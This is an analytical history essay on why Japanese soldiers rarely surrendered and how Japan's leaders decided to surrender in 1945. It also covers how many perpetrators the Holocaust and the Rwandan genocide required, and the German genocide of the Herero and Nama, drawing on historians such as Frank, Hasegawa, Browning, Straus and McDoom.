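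### Saipan, Iwo Jima and Okinawa

| Island | Battle | Japanese garrison | Prisoners | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saipan | June–July 1944 | 29,662 | about 920 | 3% |
| Iwo Jima | February–March 1945 | about 20,000 | 216 | 1% |
| Okinawa | April–June 1945 | about 117,000 | 7,401 | 6% |

The Saipan garrison figure includes construction and supply units and comes from *Japanese Order of Battle*, an appendix to the US Marine Corps history of the battle. *Rare Japanese Battlefield Surrenders* (Far Outliers, 2025), an extract from a book by James Holland and Al Murray, gives 6,821 American dead and 19,217 wounded for Iwo Jima.

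The Okinawa garrison figure is the roughly 110,000 Japanese dead reported in *The Battle Ends*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, plus 7,401 prisoners. Of those prisoners, 3,339 were unarmed labourers. A later count that runs into July gives 11,250 prisoners, about 12% of a smaller estimate of the garrison. Many of these prisoners were recent local conscripts without a regular soldier's training.

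Before August 1945, the Allies captured only 35,000 to 50,000 Japanese servicemen. Surrenders by organised units were extremely rare, but in May 1945 the remnants of one battalion, led by their lieutenant colonel, surrendered to the Australians in New Guinea.

### Why so few surrendered

Japan had not always treated surrender as a disgrace. It punished few of the men who returned from Russian captivity after the war of 1904–05. Attitudes hardened after the First World War, and in 1941 the army issued every soldier a code with the instruction never to live to experience the shame of being a prisoner. From 1942 an officer who surrendered his troops faced at least six months in prison, whatever the circumstances. The government did not tell families that their men were alive in enemy camps. Medical officers killed some of the wounded who could not be moved and gave others grenades to kill themselves.

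Japanese soldiers also expected the Americans to kill them. On Okinawa, according to *The Battle Ends*, officers kept discipline by telling their men that there was no alternative to death. Even most of those who surrendered in the Pacific War expected to die. A wartime report by the US Office of War Information suggested that this fear might matter more than disgrace or the wish to die for Japan.

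The fear had some basis. Ferguson, in *You don't win wars just by killing people*, quotes the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who wrote in New Guinea in 1944 that American troops thought nothing of shooting a Japanese soldier who tried to surrender. Allied soldiers were angry about Japanese atrocities against prisoners. They also knew that some Japanese had pretended to surrender to ambush their captors, and that wounded men had used grenades on soldiers who came to help them. These false surrenders made genuine ones more dangerous, and the Japanese had another reason to fight on when prisoners were killed.

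Ferguson concludes that killing prisoners prolonged enemy resistance, and that surrender had become too dangerous in the Pacific and on the Eastern Front. Evidence from the last days on Okinawa suggests this was only part of the explanation. By then a soldier who kept fighting had almost no chance of surviving, so even a small chance of being spared should have made him surrender. Many cornered men instead killed themselves by holding grenades to their stomachs. They were not simply trying to survive, although some may have expected the Americans to torture them before killing them.

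### American efforts to take prisoners

From May 1944 senior American commanders tried to get their troops to take more prisoners. They used training programmes to explain that prisoners provided intelligence and that Japanese soldiers who expected decent treatment would surrender sooner. Some units offered extra leave and ice cream for bringing in prisoners alive, which gave individual soldiers a share of the benefit that otherwise went to the whole army.

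On Okinawa, American aircraft dropped about eight million leaflets. Psywarrior's *OKINAWA PSYOP* reproduces one called "The Living", which showed some of the 7,519 men who, according to the leaflet, had already surrendered. On 10 June the American commander, General Simon Buckner, sent a letter inviting his opponent, General Mitsuru Ushijima, to negotiate. The letter took a week to reach Ushijima, who found it hilarious. On 17 June an American division stopped firing for an hour while interpreters appealed over loudspeakers. A few Japanese soldiers came forward, watched and disappeared, and others shot three holes in a loudspeaker.

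Appeals from other Japanese worked better. A captured sergeant called from a boat to soldiers on the shore. He sometimes ordered them to strip to their loincloths and walk to the American lines, and they often obeyed. Two prisoners the Americans nicknamed "Murrymoto" and "Goto" went back to the caves with cigarettes as proof of good treatment and brought out several hundred men.

| Period on Okinawa, 1945 | Prisoners per day |
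|---|---|
| First 70 days | under 4 |
| 12–18 June | over 50 |
| 19 June | 343 |
| 20 June | 977 |

These figures can't show how much the campaign achieved, because the Japanese army was collapsing at the same time. It had lost its last defensible ground on 17 June, and the Americans had pushed its men almost into the sea. About 3,000 Japanese soldiers died on 20 June, the day of the 977 surrenders. Some prisoners claimed that others had wanted to surrender but found no opportunity. Dollery and Parsons think that American appeals had little success in the Pacific until the emperor's broadcast, and that Ferguson's theory fully fits only the Eastern Front.

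### German surrenders in the west and the east

Germany is a better test of the captor's influence because its soldiers faced very different captors. Ferguson (2004) estimates that 0.15% of German prisoners in American hands died, compared with about 36% of those in Soviet hands. Germany had started the killing in the east. More than half of its Soviet prisoners died, compared with only one in 29 of its British prisoners.

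In April 1945 more than 300,000 Germans surrendered to the Americans in the Ruhr, although their own side was executing deserters. Many German troops in the east kept fighting and retreating, hoping to reach the western Allies. In early May, soldiers who had escaped the battles around Berlin crossed the Elbe to surrender to the Americans, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, Hitler's successor, delayed a general surrender partly to give others time to do the same. By Ferguson's count, 4.4 million Germans became prisoners in the last three months of the war.

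Unlike those in the west, German soldiers in the east were also fighting to cover the flight of civilians from the Red Army, which had suffered terribly at German hands. But men who marched west to surrender had already decided to give up and were choosing between captors. Large numbers of Germans had also surrendered in Tunisia in 1943, well before the Allied propaganda to which Ferguson gives much of the credit.

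### The demand for unconditional surrender

President Roosevelt announced in January 1943 that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender from Germany, Italy and Japan. The American scholar Robert Newman writes that American leaders feared an armistice like the one in 1918 would lead to another Japanese war of conquest a generation later. This was a commitment problem, since they did not trust Japan to keep its promises if the same system stayed in power. Unconditional surrender would also give the occupiers the legal authority to change that system.

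A demand like this can make an enemy fight on to the end, as Paraguay did in the 1860s. Japan's leaders hoped to get better terms by winning one more battle. Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* describes their plan, Ketsu Go. They thought American morale was brittle and that heavy casualties in the first invasion of the home islands would force the United States to offer those terms. They correctly guessed that the Americans planned to land in southern Kyushu and moved troops there.

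The Americans had expected to face six divisions on Kyushu in the landing planned for 1 November. By August, they had identified fourteen from intercepted messages. Japan also had about 10,700 aircraft, many intended for suicide attacks, rather than the 2,500 to 3,000 originally estimated. General Douglas MacArthur was to lead the invasion, and his chief of intelligence warned that the attackers might not outnumber the defenders. In May, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the senior naval commander in the Pacific, had privately withdrawn his support for any invasion.

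The Japanese plan worked only if the Americans invaded, and they could instead keep bombing and blockading Japan. The average Japanese diet had already fallen from 2,000 calories a day in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945, and officials expected that year's rice harvest to be more than a quarter below the previous one. About half the population lived in areas that depended on food from elsewhere. American mines and submarines had stopped most coastal shipping, and a new bombing directive on 11 August gave priority to the railways. Frank estimates that this would soon have put millions of people at risk of starvation.

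Historians disagree about whether the Allies could have ended the war sooner by promising to keep the emperor. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that such a promise, if Stalin had also signed it, would have strengthened the Japanese officials who wanted peace. He grants that the army would still have demanded more. Frank points to telegrams from July 1945 in which Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised his government to seek unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, and the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, rejected even that.

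### The decision in August 1945

An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria, and Japan's six most senior leaders met that morning to discuss ending the war. During the meeting they heard that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki. Foreign Minister Togo wanted to accept the Allied terms if Japan could keep the imperial institution. The army minister and the heads of the army and navy staffs also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, run any war crimes trials itself and avoid an occupation. These conditions would have protected the military as an institution and some of its leaders.

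The leaders could not agree, so Hirohito decided for them that night in favour of Togo's position. The Japanese offer of 10 August would have preserved more than the throne, because it reserved the emperor's "prerogatives" as sovereign, which could have let him veto the occupiers' reforms. The American reply made him subordinate to the occupation commander, and Hirohito accepted this on 14 August.

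Hasegawa thinks Hirohito cared most about preserving the imperial house and would have sacrificed the army, and even his constitutional powers, to do it. This made surrender possible despite the demand that it be unconditional, because the American terms left him some hope of keeping the throne.

### Bombs, invasion and hunger

Wilson, in *The Bomb Didn't Beat Japan... Stalin Did*, traces the dispute over what changed Japanese leaders' minds to the historian Gar Alperovitz, who argued in 1965 that the bombs ended the war but that Japan would probably have surrendered before the planned invasion anyway. The dispute was still the subject of a Hoover Institution (2025) discussion on the eightieth anniversary.

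Hasegawa gives the Soviet attack the most weight. Japan had hoped that Moscow would mediate a peace, and it kept hoping after Hiroshima. On 7 August Togo urgently told his ambassador to get an answer from the Soviets. The Supreme War Council did not meet until the morning of the Soviet attack. On 13 August the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, argued that Japan should settle while it could still deal with the United States. If it delayed, he said, the Soviets would take the northern island of Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea. Hasegawa concludes that the Soviet attack alone would almost certainly have brought surrender before November, and that the two bombs alone probably would not have.

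The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Hasegawa acknowledges that Suzuki had ordered the council meeting before he heard of the Soviet attack. The army was also still investigating the Hiroshima bomb. Nor did the Soviet attack persuade every general to stop fighting. Torashiro Kawabe, the deputy chief of the army staff, wrote in his diary that "the Soviets have finally risen", then proposed martial law and more fighting. Hasegawa reads this as shock and desperation. Kawabe said after the war that the atomic bomb and the Soviet attack had come so close together that he couldn't tell which was decisive.

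Frank begins with Hirohito's own explanations for the surrender. Hirohito cited his loss of faith in Ketsu Go, the destruction from conventional and atomic bombing, and the "domestic situation", by which Japanese leaders meant the danger that a hungry and exhausted population would revolt. On 12 August the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they let the government surrender without admitting this fear. Frank prefers evidence from August 1945 to later recollections. But Hasegawa points out that the main evidence that Hirohito mentioned the bomb on the night of 9–10 August comes from an officer who was not in the room.

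The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that the blockade, the threat of invasion and the Soviet attack convinced Japan's leaders that they could not defend the home islands, and that bombing cities mattered little. *The Winning Weapon?* also emphasizes the Soviet attack. It argues that after Hiroshima Japan could still have sought Soviet mediation or tried to inflict heavy losses on an invading army, the plan known as Ketsu Go, but that the Soviet attack made both impossible. Suzuki partly contradicted this in December 1945, when he testified that the leaders expected the Americans not to invade now that they had the atomic bomb, which would have made Ketsu Go pointless. The army's planners apparently disagreed and still expected a landing.

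The Soviet attack clearly ended Japan's hope of mediation, while the bombs and the blockade made it more likely that Japan would never get the battle it was preparing for. Because the bombs and the Soviet attack came within days of each other, the evidence cannot show that any one of these pressures would have been enough to bring about surrender. The US Strategic Bombing Survey made the most confident claim to the contrary, concluding in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by November without either the bombs or the Soviet attack. The historian Barton Bernstein showed that this conclusion does not follow from the survey's own evidence.

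### Getting the army to obey

American planners had worried that Japan's forces might ignore a surrender, which would mean defeating four to five million armed men one garrison at a time. On the night of 14 August, officers who wanted to continue the war seized the Imperial Palace. The coup failed because senior generals, above all the army minister, Korechika Anami, refused to join it. Commanders in China and South-East Asia then announced that they would not comply with the surrender, and it took several days to persuade them.

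Hirohito's broadcast to the public on 15 August mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb". His message to the armed forces two days later left out the bomb and cited the Soviet attack. Frank thinks the Soviet threat mattered more to commanders overseas, who knew little about atomic weapons or hunger at home. Hasegawa takes the message as evidence that the Soviet attack was a stronger argument than the bomb for soldiers generally. On 29 August a Japanese colonel on Okinawa, who had been hiding in caves since June, surrendered with more than 400 men.

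The Japanese government asked the Allies to call these men "surrendered personnel" instead of prisoners of war, which spared them the disgrace but also deprived them of legal protection. Their treatment depended on who held them. The Soviet Union took about 640,000 military prisoners, put many of them to work in Siberia, and acknowledged that some 62,000 died.

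## How many killers a genocide needs: the Holocaust and Rwanda

A government that sets out to destroy a people normally needs others to do the killing. If most people refused to kill unarmed civilians, their refusal would limit the government, as mutinies limited generals in 1917. The Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide suggest that this limit is weak. In Rwanda in 1994, about 200,000 people joined in the attacks. At Treblinka, a German camp in occupied Poland, fewer than 200 officials and guards killed about 925,000 people.

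### Counting the attackers in Rwanda

The genocide began after the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana on 6 April 1994. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government within days and directed a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. It ended in July, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, won the civil war.

In *Contested Counting* (2020), the political scientist Omar McDoom estimates that about 800,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda before the genocide and that between 278,000 and 309,000 survived. That means 491,000 to 522,000 died, nearly two thirds of the Tutsi population. The Rwandan government's figure is just over a million. McDoom rejects it because it would require a pre-war Tutsi population of about 1.3 million, far more than either the census or local records suggest.

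Estimates of the number of perpetrators in the Rwandan genocide once ranged from tens of thousands to three million, a figure that would have included every Hutu adult. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, based his estimate on the size of the groups that attacked. He counted anyone who took part in an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, even if they struck nobody, but excluded people who only looted.

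Straus interviewed 210 sentenced prisoners who had confessed, chosen mostly at random from lists in 15 prisons. He asked how many people had joined their attack and how many *cellules*, the smallest administrative units, they had come from. The average was 22 attackers per cellule, which he then scaled up to the whole country.

| Step | Number of perpetrators |
|---|---|
| 22 attackers in each of 5,852 cellules | 128,744 |
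| Raise to 30–35 per cellule, because groups changed over time | 175,560–204,820 |
| Add 10,000 soldiers and militiamen | 185,560–214,820 |
| Reduce for 11 districts with few Tutsi or an early RPF victory | 178,300–207,560 |

He rounded the result to between 175,000 and 210,000, or 14 to 17% of active adult Hutu men. He made the biggest adjustment, from 22 to between 30 and 35, using his own judgement because he knew of no systematic way to calculate it. Prisoners had little reason to lie about a group's size when he did not ask them to name its members, but many could only guess.

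Court records lead to a similar answer. Rwanda tried genocide suspects in community courts called *gacaca*. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched the records of about 1.6 million trials to individual people. They found that the courts had convicted between 229,000 and 234,000 people of violence, and more than 600,000 others only of property crimes. The courts made mistakes and missed some people who took part. Other estimates are higher, including one of 423,000 by McDoom. In his book chapter *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not* (McDoom, 2020), he concludes that a minority of Hutu men, one in five, committed an act of violence.

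Most of the attackers may have killed nobody. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. In his illustration, 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate and accounted for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths. The other 20,000 perpetrators, who were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians, would have killed nearly 19 people each. Prisoners may have understated what they did, and Straus chose 20,000 only as an example. But a soldier with grenades or an automatic rifle could kill ten or more people in a single attack on a crowded church, and many of these men moved from one massacre to the next. Court records suggest violence was less concentrated, with 11% of offenders responsible for a quarter of the violent crimes, but they count crimes rather than deaths.

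### How Rwandans joined in

Local leaders and armed groups recruited people face to face, at markets, on roads and at their homes. Nearly everyone attacked in a group, and only one of the 210 prisoners Straus interviewed had acted alone. Refusing could be dangerous, because the attackers also killed Hutu who would not take part.

*Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (McDoom, 2013) maps the homes of all 3,426 residents of one community. A man was more likely to take part if a larger share of his neighbours or his household did. The typical participant was a middle-aged husband and father. McDoom also mapped the social networks of 130 Rwandans and found that the killers knew more people than non-participants did (*Social networks and close quarters*, LSE, 2021). Someone who lived alone at the top of a hill was much less likely to join.

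McDoom attributes these patterns to influence between neighbours and relatives, who could persuade, shame or threaten each other. The map alone cannot prove this, because neighbours may have other things in common, such as a local leader who came to their doors. He also thinks motives varied, and sorts Rwandans into extremists, opportunists, conformists and pacifists. A man who did not hate Tutsi might still join because he wanted their land or cattle, or feared his neighbours' reaction.

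*Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom, 2005) argues that the state's commitment to the genocide triggered the killing by making it legitimate and free of punishment. McDoom later put more weight on pressure from below, because violence had begun in some areas before the extremists controlled the government. Straus found one government-controlled district, Giti, where no genocide took place. Accounts differ on whether its mayor or the RPF's early arrival prevented it.

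### The offer at Józefów

The best-known study of how ordinary men became killers is about Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) draws on the postwar interrogations of 210 of its men. They were mostly working-class men from Hamburg, too old for front-line service, with an average age of 39. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party, and all had grown up before it took power.

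On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the 1,800 Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp, and shoot about 1,500 women, children and old people. Trapp was in tears, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and after Trapp had silenced an angry captain, ten or twelve more followed.

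Others dropped out later. Some asked their sergeants for different duties, hid among the trucks or deliberately missed. Several stopped after one or two shootings. The rest kept shooting until dusk, by which time about 1,500 people were dead. In *Ordinary Men*, his 1992 book on the battalion, Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men became killers and between 10 and 20% did not.

Fear of punishment does not explain why the men took part. Those who refused were given extra guard duty, insulted or passed over for promotion, and one lieutenant who openly objected went home to Hamburg and was promoted. In hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant or lawyer could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning puts more weight on conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre even if some men dropped out, so a man who refused left the work to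 his comrades and risked being shunned by the only people he knew in a hostile country. Most of the men who did refuse said they were too weak to shoot, which avoided accusing the others of doing wrong.

Refusing excused individual policemen from shooting but did not save the victims. Officers also learned to make the killing easier for their men. For small shootings, they asked for volunteers or picked men they knew to be willing. In many later operations, the policemen surrounded a ghetto while auxiliaries from the Trawniki training camp drove people out of their homes, and trains then took the victims to Treblinka. The policemen later described these deportations with little sense of responsibility.

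Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, drawing on Browning's book, attributes the shooting of more than 38,000 Jews and the deportation of another 45,000 to the battalion. The Security Police supplied the shooters at the largest massacres, at the Majdanek and Poniatowa camps in November 1943, so the first figure does not mean 76 shootings per man.

### Goldhagen's explanation

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied some of the same testimony and reached a different conclusion, which he defended against Browning at a symposium published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). He argued that since the nineteenth century it had been normal in Germany to believe that Jews were evil and dangerous and had to be eliminated. In his view, the killers shared this belief and thought the killing was right. He considered them a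 fair sample of German society and concluded that most other Germans would have done the same.

Goldhagen's best evidence concerns zeal and cruelty, which peer pressure explains poorly. One member of the battalion recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Policemen displayed photographs of their operations and ordered copies. In the last weeks of the war, guards marched about 580 Jewish women and 600 other women prisoners away from the Helmbrechts camp. Although one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews, they killed 275 of the Jewish women and, according to Goldhagen, none of the others.

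These examples show that it mattered a great deal who the victims were, but not that nearly all Germans were ready to kill. Many of the men at Józefów were horrified at first, and the auxiliaries who did much of the work in the ghettos were Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians. But Browning can't rule out hatred as a motive, since the interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and the men had good reason not to mention it. He thinks years of racist propaganda made it easier for the policemen to go along with the group.

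Goldhagen and Browning agree that Germany did not run short of killers. Goldhagen notes that the authorities assigned almost anyone who was available, and that officers in at least nine police battalions told their men they did not have to kill. Browning calls Battalion 101 the "dregs" of the available manpower. In mid-March 1942 at least three quarters of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive, and eleven months later at least three quarters were dead. Germany did this during the crisis of its war in Russia while diverting almost no real military resources to clearing the ghettos.

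### Treblinka

A battalion took all day to shoot 1,500 people at Józefów. Between late July and September 1942, the Germans deported about 265,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto to Treblinka, or more than 4,000 a day. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Treblinka* puts the German staff of the killing centre at 25 to 35 and the guard unit at 90 to 150 auxiliaries. The guard figure fits Browning's estimate that auxiliaries in such camps outnumbered Germans by about four to one, though it may include guards at the nearby labour camp.

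The camp needed few staff because the Germans brought victims in by batches, deceived them, and forced prisoners to do much of the work. Trains of 50 or 60 cars stopped at a nearby station, and the Germans brought 20 cars at a time into the camp. A fake railway station and a story about a transit camp kept the victims from realising they were about to be killed. Guards made them undress and drove them along a fenced path into gas chambers labelled as showers, where a large engine pumped in exhaust fumes. Jewish prisoners, working under threat of death, removed the bodies and sorted the belongings. The staff regularly murdered these workers and replaced them with people from new transports. On 2 August 1943 the prisoners revolted, and more than 300 escaped, but by then the killing at the camp was almost finished.

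Dividing deaths by direct perpetrators shows how much the method mattered.

| Place | Deaths | Perpetrators | Deaths per perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 491,000–522,000 Tutsi | 175,000–210,000 attackers | 2.3–3.0 |
| Józefów | about 1,500 | about 500 policemen | 3 |
| Treblinka | about 925,000 | 115–185 staff and guards | 5,000–8,000 |

The Rwandan ratio stays low whichever estimates are used. The government's death toll would raise it to between 5 and 6, and McDoom's count of perpetrators would lower it to just over 1. The Treblinka ratio is less certain. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Treblinka Key Dates* gives a range of 870,000 to 925,000 deaths. The staff figures also appear to count only the men serving at any one time, and more than that served there over fourteen months. Straus, by contrast, tried to count everyone who ever joined an attack. Even if the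 full staff was several times larger, each member would still account for hundreds of times as many deaths as a Rwandan attacker.

We can learn little about individuals from such averages. Human Rights Watch warns that no simple formula relates the number of killers to the number of victims in Rwanda, where several attackers sometimes killed one person together.

The ratio for Treblinka also leaves out most of the people who made the killing possible. Police and auxiliaries emptied the ghettos, railway workers ran the trains, and officials drew up lists and confiscated property. Polish informers helped Battalion 101 find Jews who had fled to the forests. Goldhagen estimates that well over 100,000 Germans took part in the extermination of the Jews, and German prosecutors have catalogued more than 333,000 people, not all German, who served in camps, ghettos and other institutions used for killing.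 Dividing six million Jewish deaths by these two figures gives about 60 and 18 deaths per person, much closer to the ratio for Rwanda than to the one for Treblinka. The Rwandan ratio also leaves people out, including officials who gave orders, broadcasters who incited the killing, and members of night patrols who never attacked anyone.

### How many people have to be willing

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that mass killing does not need broad public support. Small groups of leaders decide on it, usually because they think it will solve a serious political or military problem. To carry it out, they need a fairly small number of armed and organised men, and a public that does not interfere. On this view, it is usually a mistake to ask why a whole society wanted to kill, because most people only had to stay passive.

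Treblinka fits this argument well, and so does Straus's account of Rwanda, in which a few well-armed men did most of the killing. Although 200,000 Rwandans took part, the organisers may not have needed so many. Most of the large massacres took place at churches, schools and government buildings where Tutsi had gathered, so soldiers and militiamen could do much of the killing themselves.

But armed men still have to find their victims. In Rwanda, crowds searched houses, fields and marshes and manned roadblocks, and neighbours knew who was Tutsi. Without this help, many more Tutsi might have stayed hidden until the RPF arrived. In Poland, the Germans had already confined most Jews to ghettos, so they needed far less help from the public, although they still used informers to catch those who escaped. Valentino is persuasive about the killing itself, but less so about searching and transport,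 which can require many more people. Unless machines can do their work, these people have to cooperate, though they don't have to hate the victims or see them die.

### Denmark and Bulgaria

Refusing to cooperate saved the most people where it kept victims out of the killers' hands. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, leaked a plan to arrest Denmark's nearly 8,000 Jews. Danes hid them and took about 7,200 across the strait to Sweden, which had offered them refuge. The Danish police did not help with the arrests, and the Germans caught fewer than 500 people, most of whom survived the war. Denmark had unusual advantages, including a small Jewish population, a neutral country within reach of fishing boats, and German officials who did not want to damage their relations with the Danes.

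Bulgaria was Germany's ally and had its own army and police, so the Germans could not easily deport its Jews without its help. In early 1943 the government secretly agreed to hand over 20,000 Jews. When word got out, Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, and leaders of the Orthodox Church protested, and the government stopped the deportations from Bulgaria's pre-war territory. It still expelled Jews from Sofia and forced many Jewish men to work in labour camps, but about 48,000 Jews survived. In the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria occupied, Bulgarian police and soldiers rounded up more than 11,000 Jews in March 1943 and handed them over to the Germans, who murdered nearly all of them at Treblinka.

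## The Herero and Nama, 1904–1908: killing people whose labour was wanted

A conqueror that has enough people willing to kill may still spare a population because it wants their labour or taxes. That motive largely failed to protect people in German South West Africa, now Namibia. Many German officials and farmers thought the colony needed Herero workers, but in 1904 the German army drove most of the Herero into a desert and kept them from the water. The government in Berlin withdrew the army's extermination order after about two months. The Germans sent the survivors to labour camps, where nearly half of the prisoners died.

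### From the rising to the extermination order

The Herero herded cattle in the centre of the colony. From 1893, German colonists took over more and more of their land and livestock. In 1903, according to Lumen Learning's *Germany and the Herero*, the Herero learned that they would have to move into reservations. They rebelled in January 1904 under their paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, and killed more than a hundred settlers.

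The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to defeat the Herero but keep them as a workforce. Wikipedia's *Herero and Namaqua genocide* quotes him rejecting the "fanatics" who wanted to destroy them. He argued that the colony needed them as cattle breeders and "especially as labourers", though he wanted them "politically dead", without chiefs or independence. But newspapers in Germany demanded a crushing victory. In May Kaiser Wilhelm II gave General Lothar von Trotha the command, against the advice of the chancellor, the war minister and the chief of the general staff.

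On 11 August Trotha attacked the Herero at the Waterberg, a plateau where they had gathered with their families and herds. He planned to surround them and force them to surrender, and the army had built camps for 8,000 prisoners. Instead the Herero broke out eastwards into the Omaheke, a nearly waterless part of the Kalahari. German troops pursued them until the end of September, chasing women and children away from the waterholes, and stopped only when they could go no further. One of Trotha's officers, Ludwig von Estorff, thought the Herero had been punished enough and wanted to negotiate, but Trotha refused.

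In his order of 2 October, Trotha announced that German soldiers would shoot every Herero man found inside the colony, armed or not, and would drive women and children back or fire at them. The Namibian's *German general Von Throtha’s order for the Ovaherero extermination* reprints the text, which also offered 5,000 marks for Maharero. Trotha told his own troops to shoot over the heads of the women and children to make them run, but they could only run back into the desert. Two days later he wrote to Berlin that the Herero nation had to be destroyed or, failing that, expelled. *The great General of the Kaiser* reproduces a Herero-language original of the order from an archive in Botswana, which counters some writers' doubts that the order existed.

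Historians disagree about when Trotha decided on extermination. Jonas Kreienbaum reviews the debate in *Genocide in Colonial Namibia* (Eckl, Häussler and Akawa, 2024). Jürgen Zimmerer thinks Trotha arrived in the colony expecting to annihilate the Herero. Isabel Hull dates the decision to mid-September, when his own troops were short of water. Matthias Häussler places it later in October, when Trotha realised that most Herero could neither cross the desert nor survive in it, and kept his men at the waterholes anyway. The camps built for 8,000 prisoners make the later dates more convincing.

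### How many Herero died

Nobody counted the Herero before the war, but the usual estimate is about 80,000. A German census in 1911 found 15,130, a fall of 81%. The Nama, who lived further south, fell from an estimated 20,000 to 9,781.

The first figure for each people is a guess, and the second leaves out anyone who had fled to British territory or was hiding from the census takers. Kreienbaum reports estimates of Herero deaths from just over 10,000 to 100,000, and the historian Andreas Eckl considers it "simply not possible to give any serious information" about the number. Brigitte Lau, who headed Namibia's national archives, argued that the usual death tolls were much too high. The estimate depends mostly on the starting population. Even if only 40,000 Herero had lived in the colony in 1904 and the census missed 5,000 survivors, about 20,000, or half, would have died.

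### Why Berlin withdrew the order

*The Prusso-German General Staff and the Herero Genocide* (Grawe, 2020) traces the withdrawal through the official correspondence. On 23 November Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff, wrote to the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, about Trotha's plans. The next day Bülow asked the Kaiser to overrule Trotha, arguing that the policy was un-Christian, economically disastrous and bad for Germany's reputation. The Kaiser hesitated, and Bülow had to press him again before the new instructions reached Trotha on 9 December. Trotha obeyed, but wrote in his diary, "I don't negotiate with the mob."

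Labour was therefore one of Bülow's three reasons, but probably not the decisive one. The colony had needed Herero workers just as much in May, when the Kaiser appointed Trotha. By November the military situation had changed. Trotha's plan required many soldiers to guard waterholes indefinitely, supplies were short, and typhus had killed 262 Germans by mid-January. As Grawe shows, Schlieffen shared Trotha's wish to annihilate the Herero, but he could see that the army lacked the capacity to finish the war this way.

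Public opinion probably doesn't explain Berlin's decision to withdraw the order either. German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)* mentions an outcry in Germany over the order. Socialists in parliament had criticised the killing of prisoners since March 1904, but their newspaper *Vorwärts* did not run its series attacking the order until August 1905, eight months after Berlin had withdrawn it.

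Trotha's treatment of the Nama is further evidence against the labour explanation. Nama fighters under Hendrik Witbooi helped the Germans against the Herero until October 1904, when they rebelled after German soldiers told some of them that the Nama would be next. Colonists valued the Nama much less than the Herero as workers and regarded them as an "unnecessary burden" even in peacetime. If labour had determined whom Trotha spared, he would have treated the Nama more harshly than the Herero. Instead, in April 1905 he offered to spare Nama who surrendered, unless they had killed whites or ordered their killing, and he tried to open talks with several Nama leaders.

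Häussler suggests that the difference lay in Trotha's relationship with the Kaiser. Wilhelm II had personally told him to crush the Herero "with all means", and Trotha took this to rule out negotiation. He had no such instructions about the Nama. This is only a hypothesis, and by 1905 Trotha was also tired of an unpopular war. But Häussler's explanation fits the evidence better than one based on the two peoples' value as workers.

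### Forced labour in the camps

The demand for labour had more influence on what happened to the survivors. On 11 December Bülow told Trotha to set up concentration camps to house and feed the remaining Herero. Missionaries persuaded thousands to come in from the bush. But German troops kept blocking the way out of the Omaheke, and Grawe notes that many Herero continued to die of thirst there.

The army put prisoners to work on railways and harbours and supplied them to private companies. By its own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners, or 45%, died between October 1904 and March 1907. The worst camp was on Shark Island, a cold, windy rock off the port of Lüderitz. In April 1907 Estorff, who by then commanded the troops in the colony, reported that 1,032 of the 1,795 people sent there since the previous September had died. Most of them were Nama, including people who had surrendered.

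Kreienbaum argues that the camps were a break with extermination. He attributes the deaths to supply problems, ignorance about scurvy, and the guards' racist indifference. Zimmerer (2024), in *From Windhoek to Auschwitz?*, calls the Shark Island camp "annihilation through neglect". Bachmann, in *Genocidal Empires* (2018), reverses the usual account. He considers the camps and the deportations of Nama to other German colonies genocide because, he argues, they were meant to destroy the two peoples as groups. He doesn't apply the term to the pursuit into the Omaheke, because Trotha could not reach the Herero there.

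Whatever the Germans intended, their need for workers did not keep the prisoners alive. The historian Susanne Kuß points out that German troops were so short of supplies that prisoners seemed to be competing with them for food. A company that used prisoners had not bought them, so it lost little when one died, though the colony as a whole lost a great deal. Farmers still complained of a labour shortage when German rule ended in 1915, even though the government had confiscated the Herero's land and forced Africans to carry passes and work for whites.

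### Why rulers keep people alive

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why a selfish ruler might treat subjects better than a passing looter would. Suppose a district produces 100 a year. A looter takes everything, and the people starve or leave, so he gets 100 once. A ruler who stays can take 40 every year and leave people enough to live on and a reason to keep working. By the third year he has collected 120. He may even gain by building roads and keeping out looters, because he gets a share of whatever people produce.

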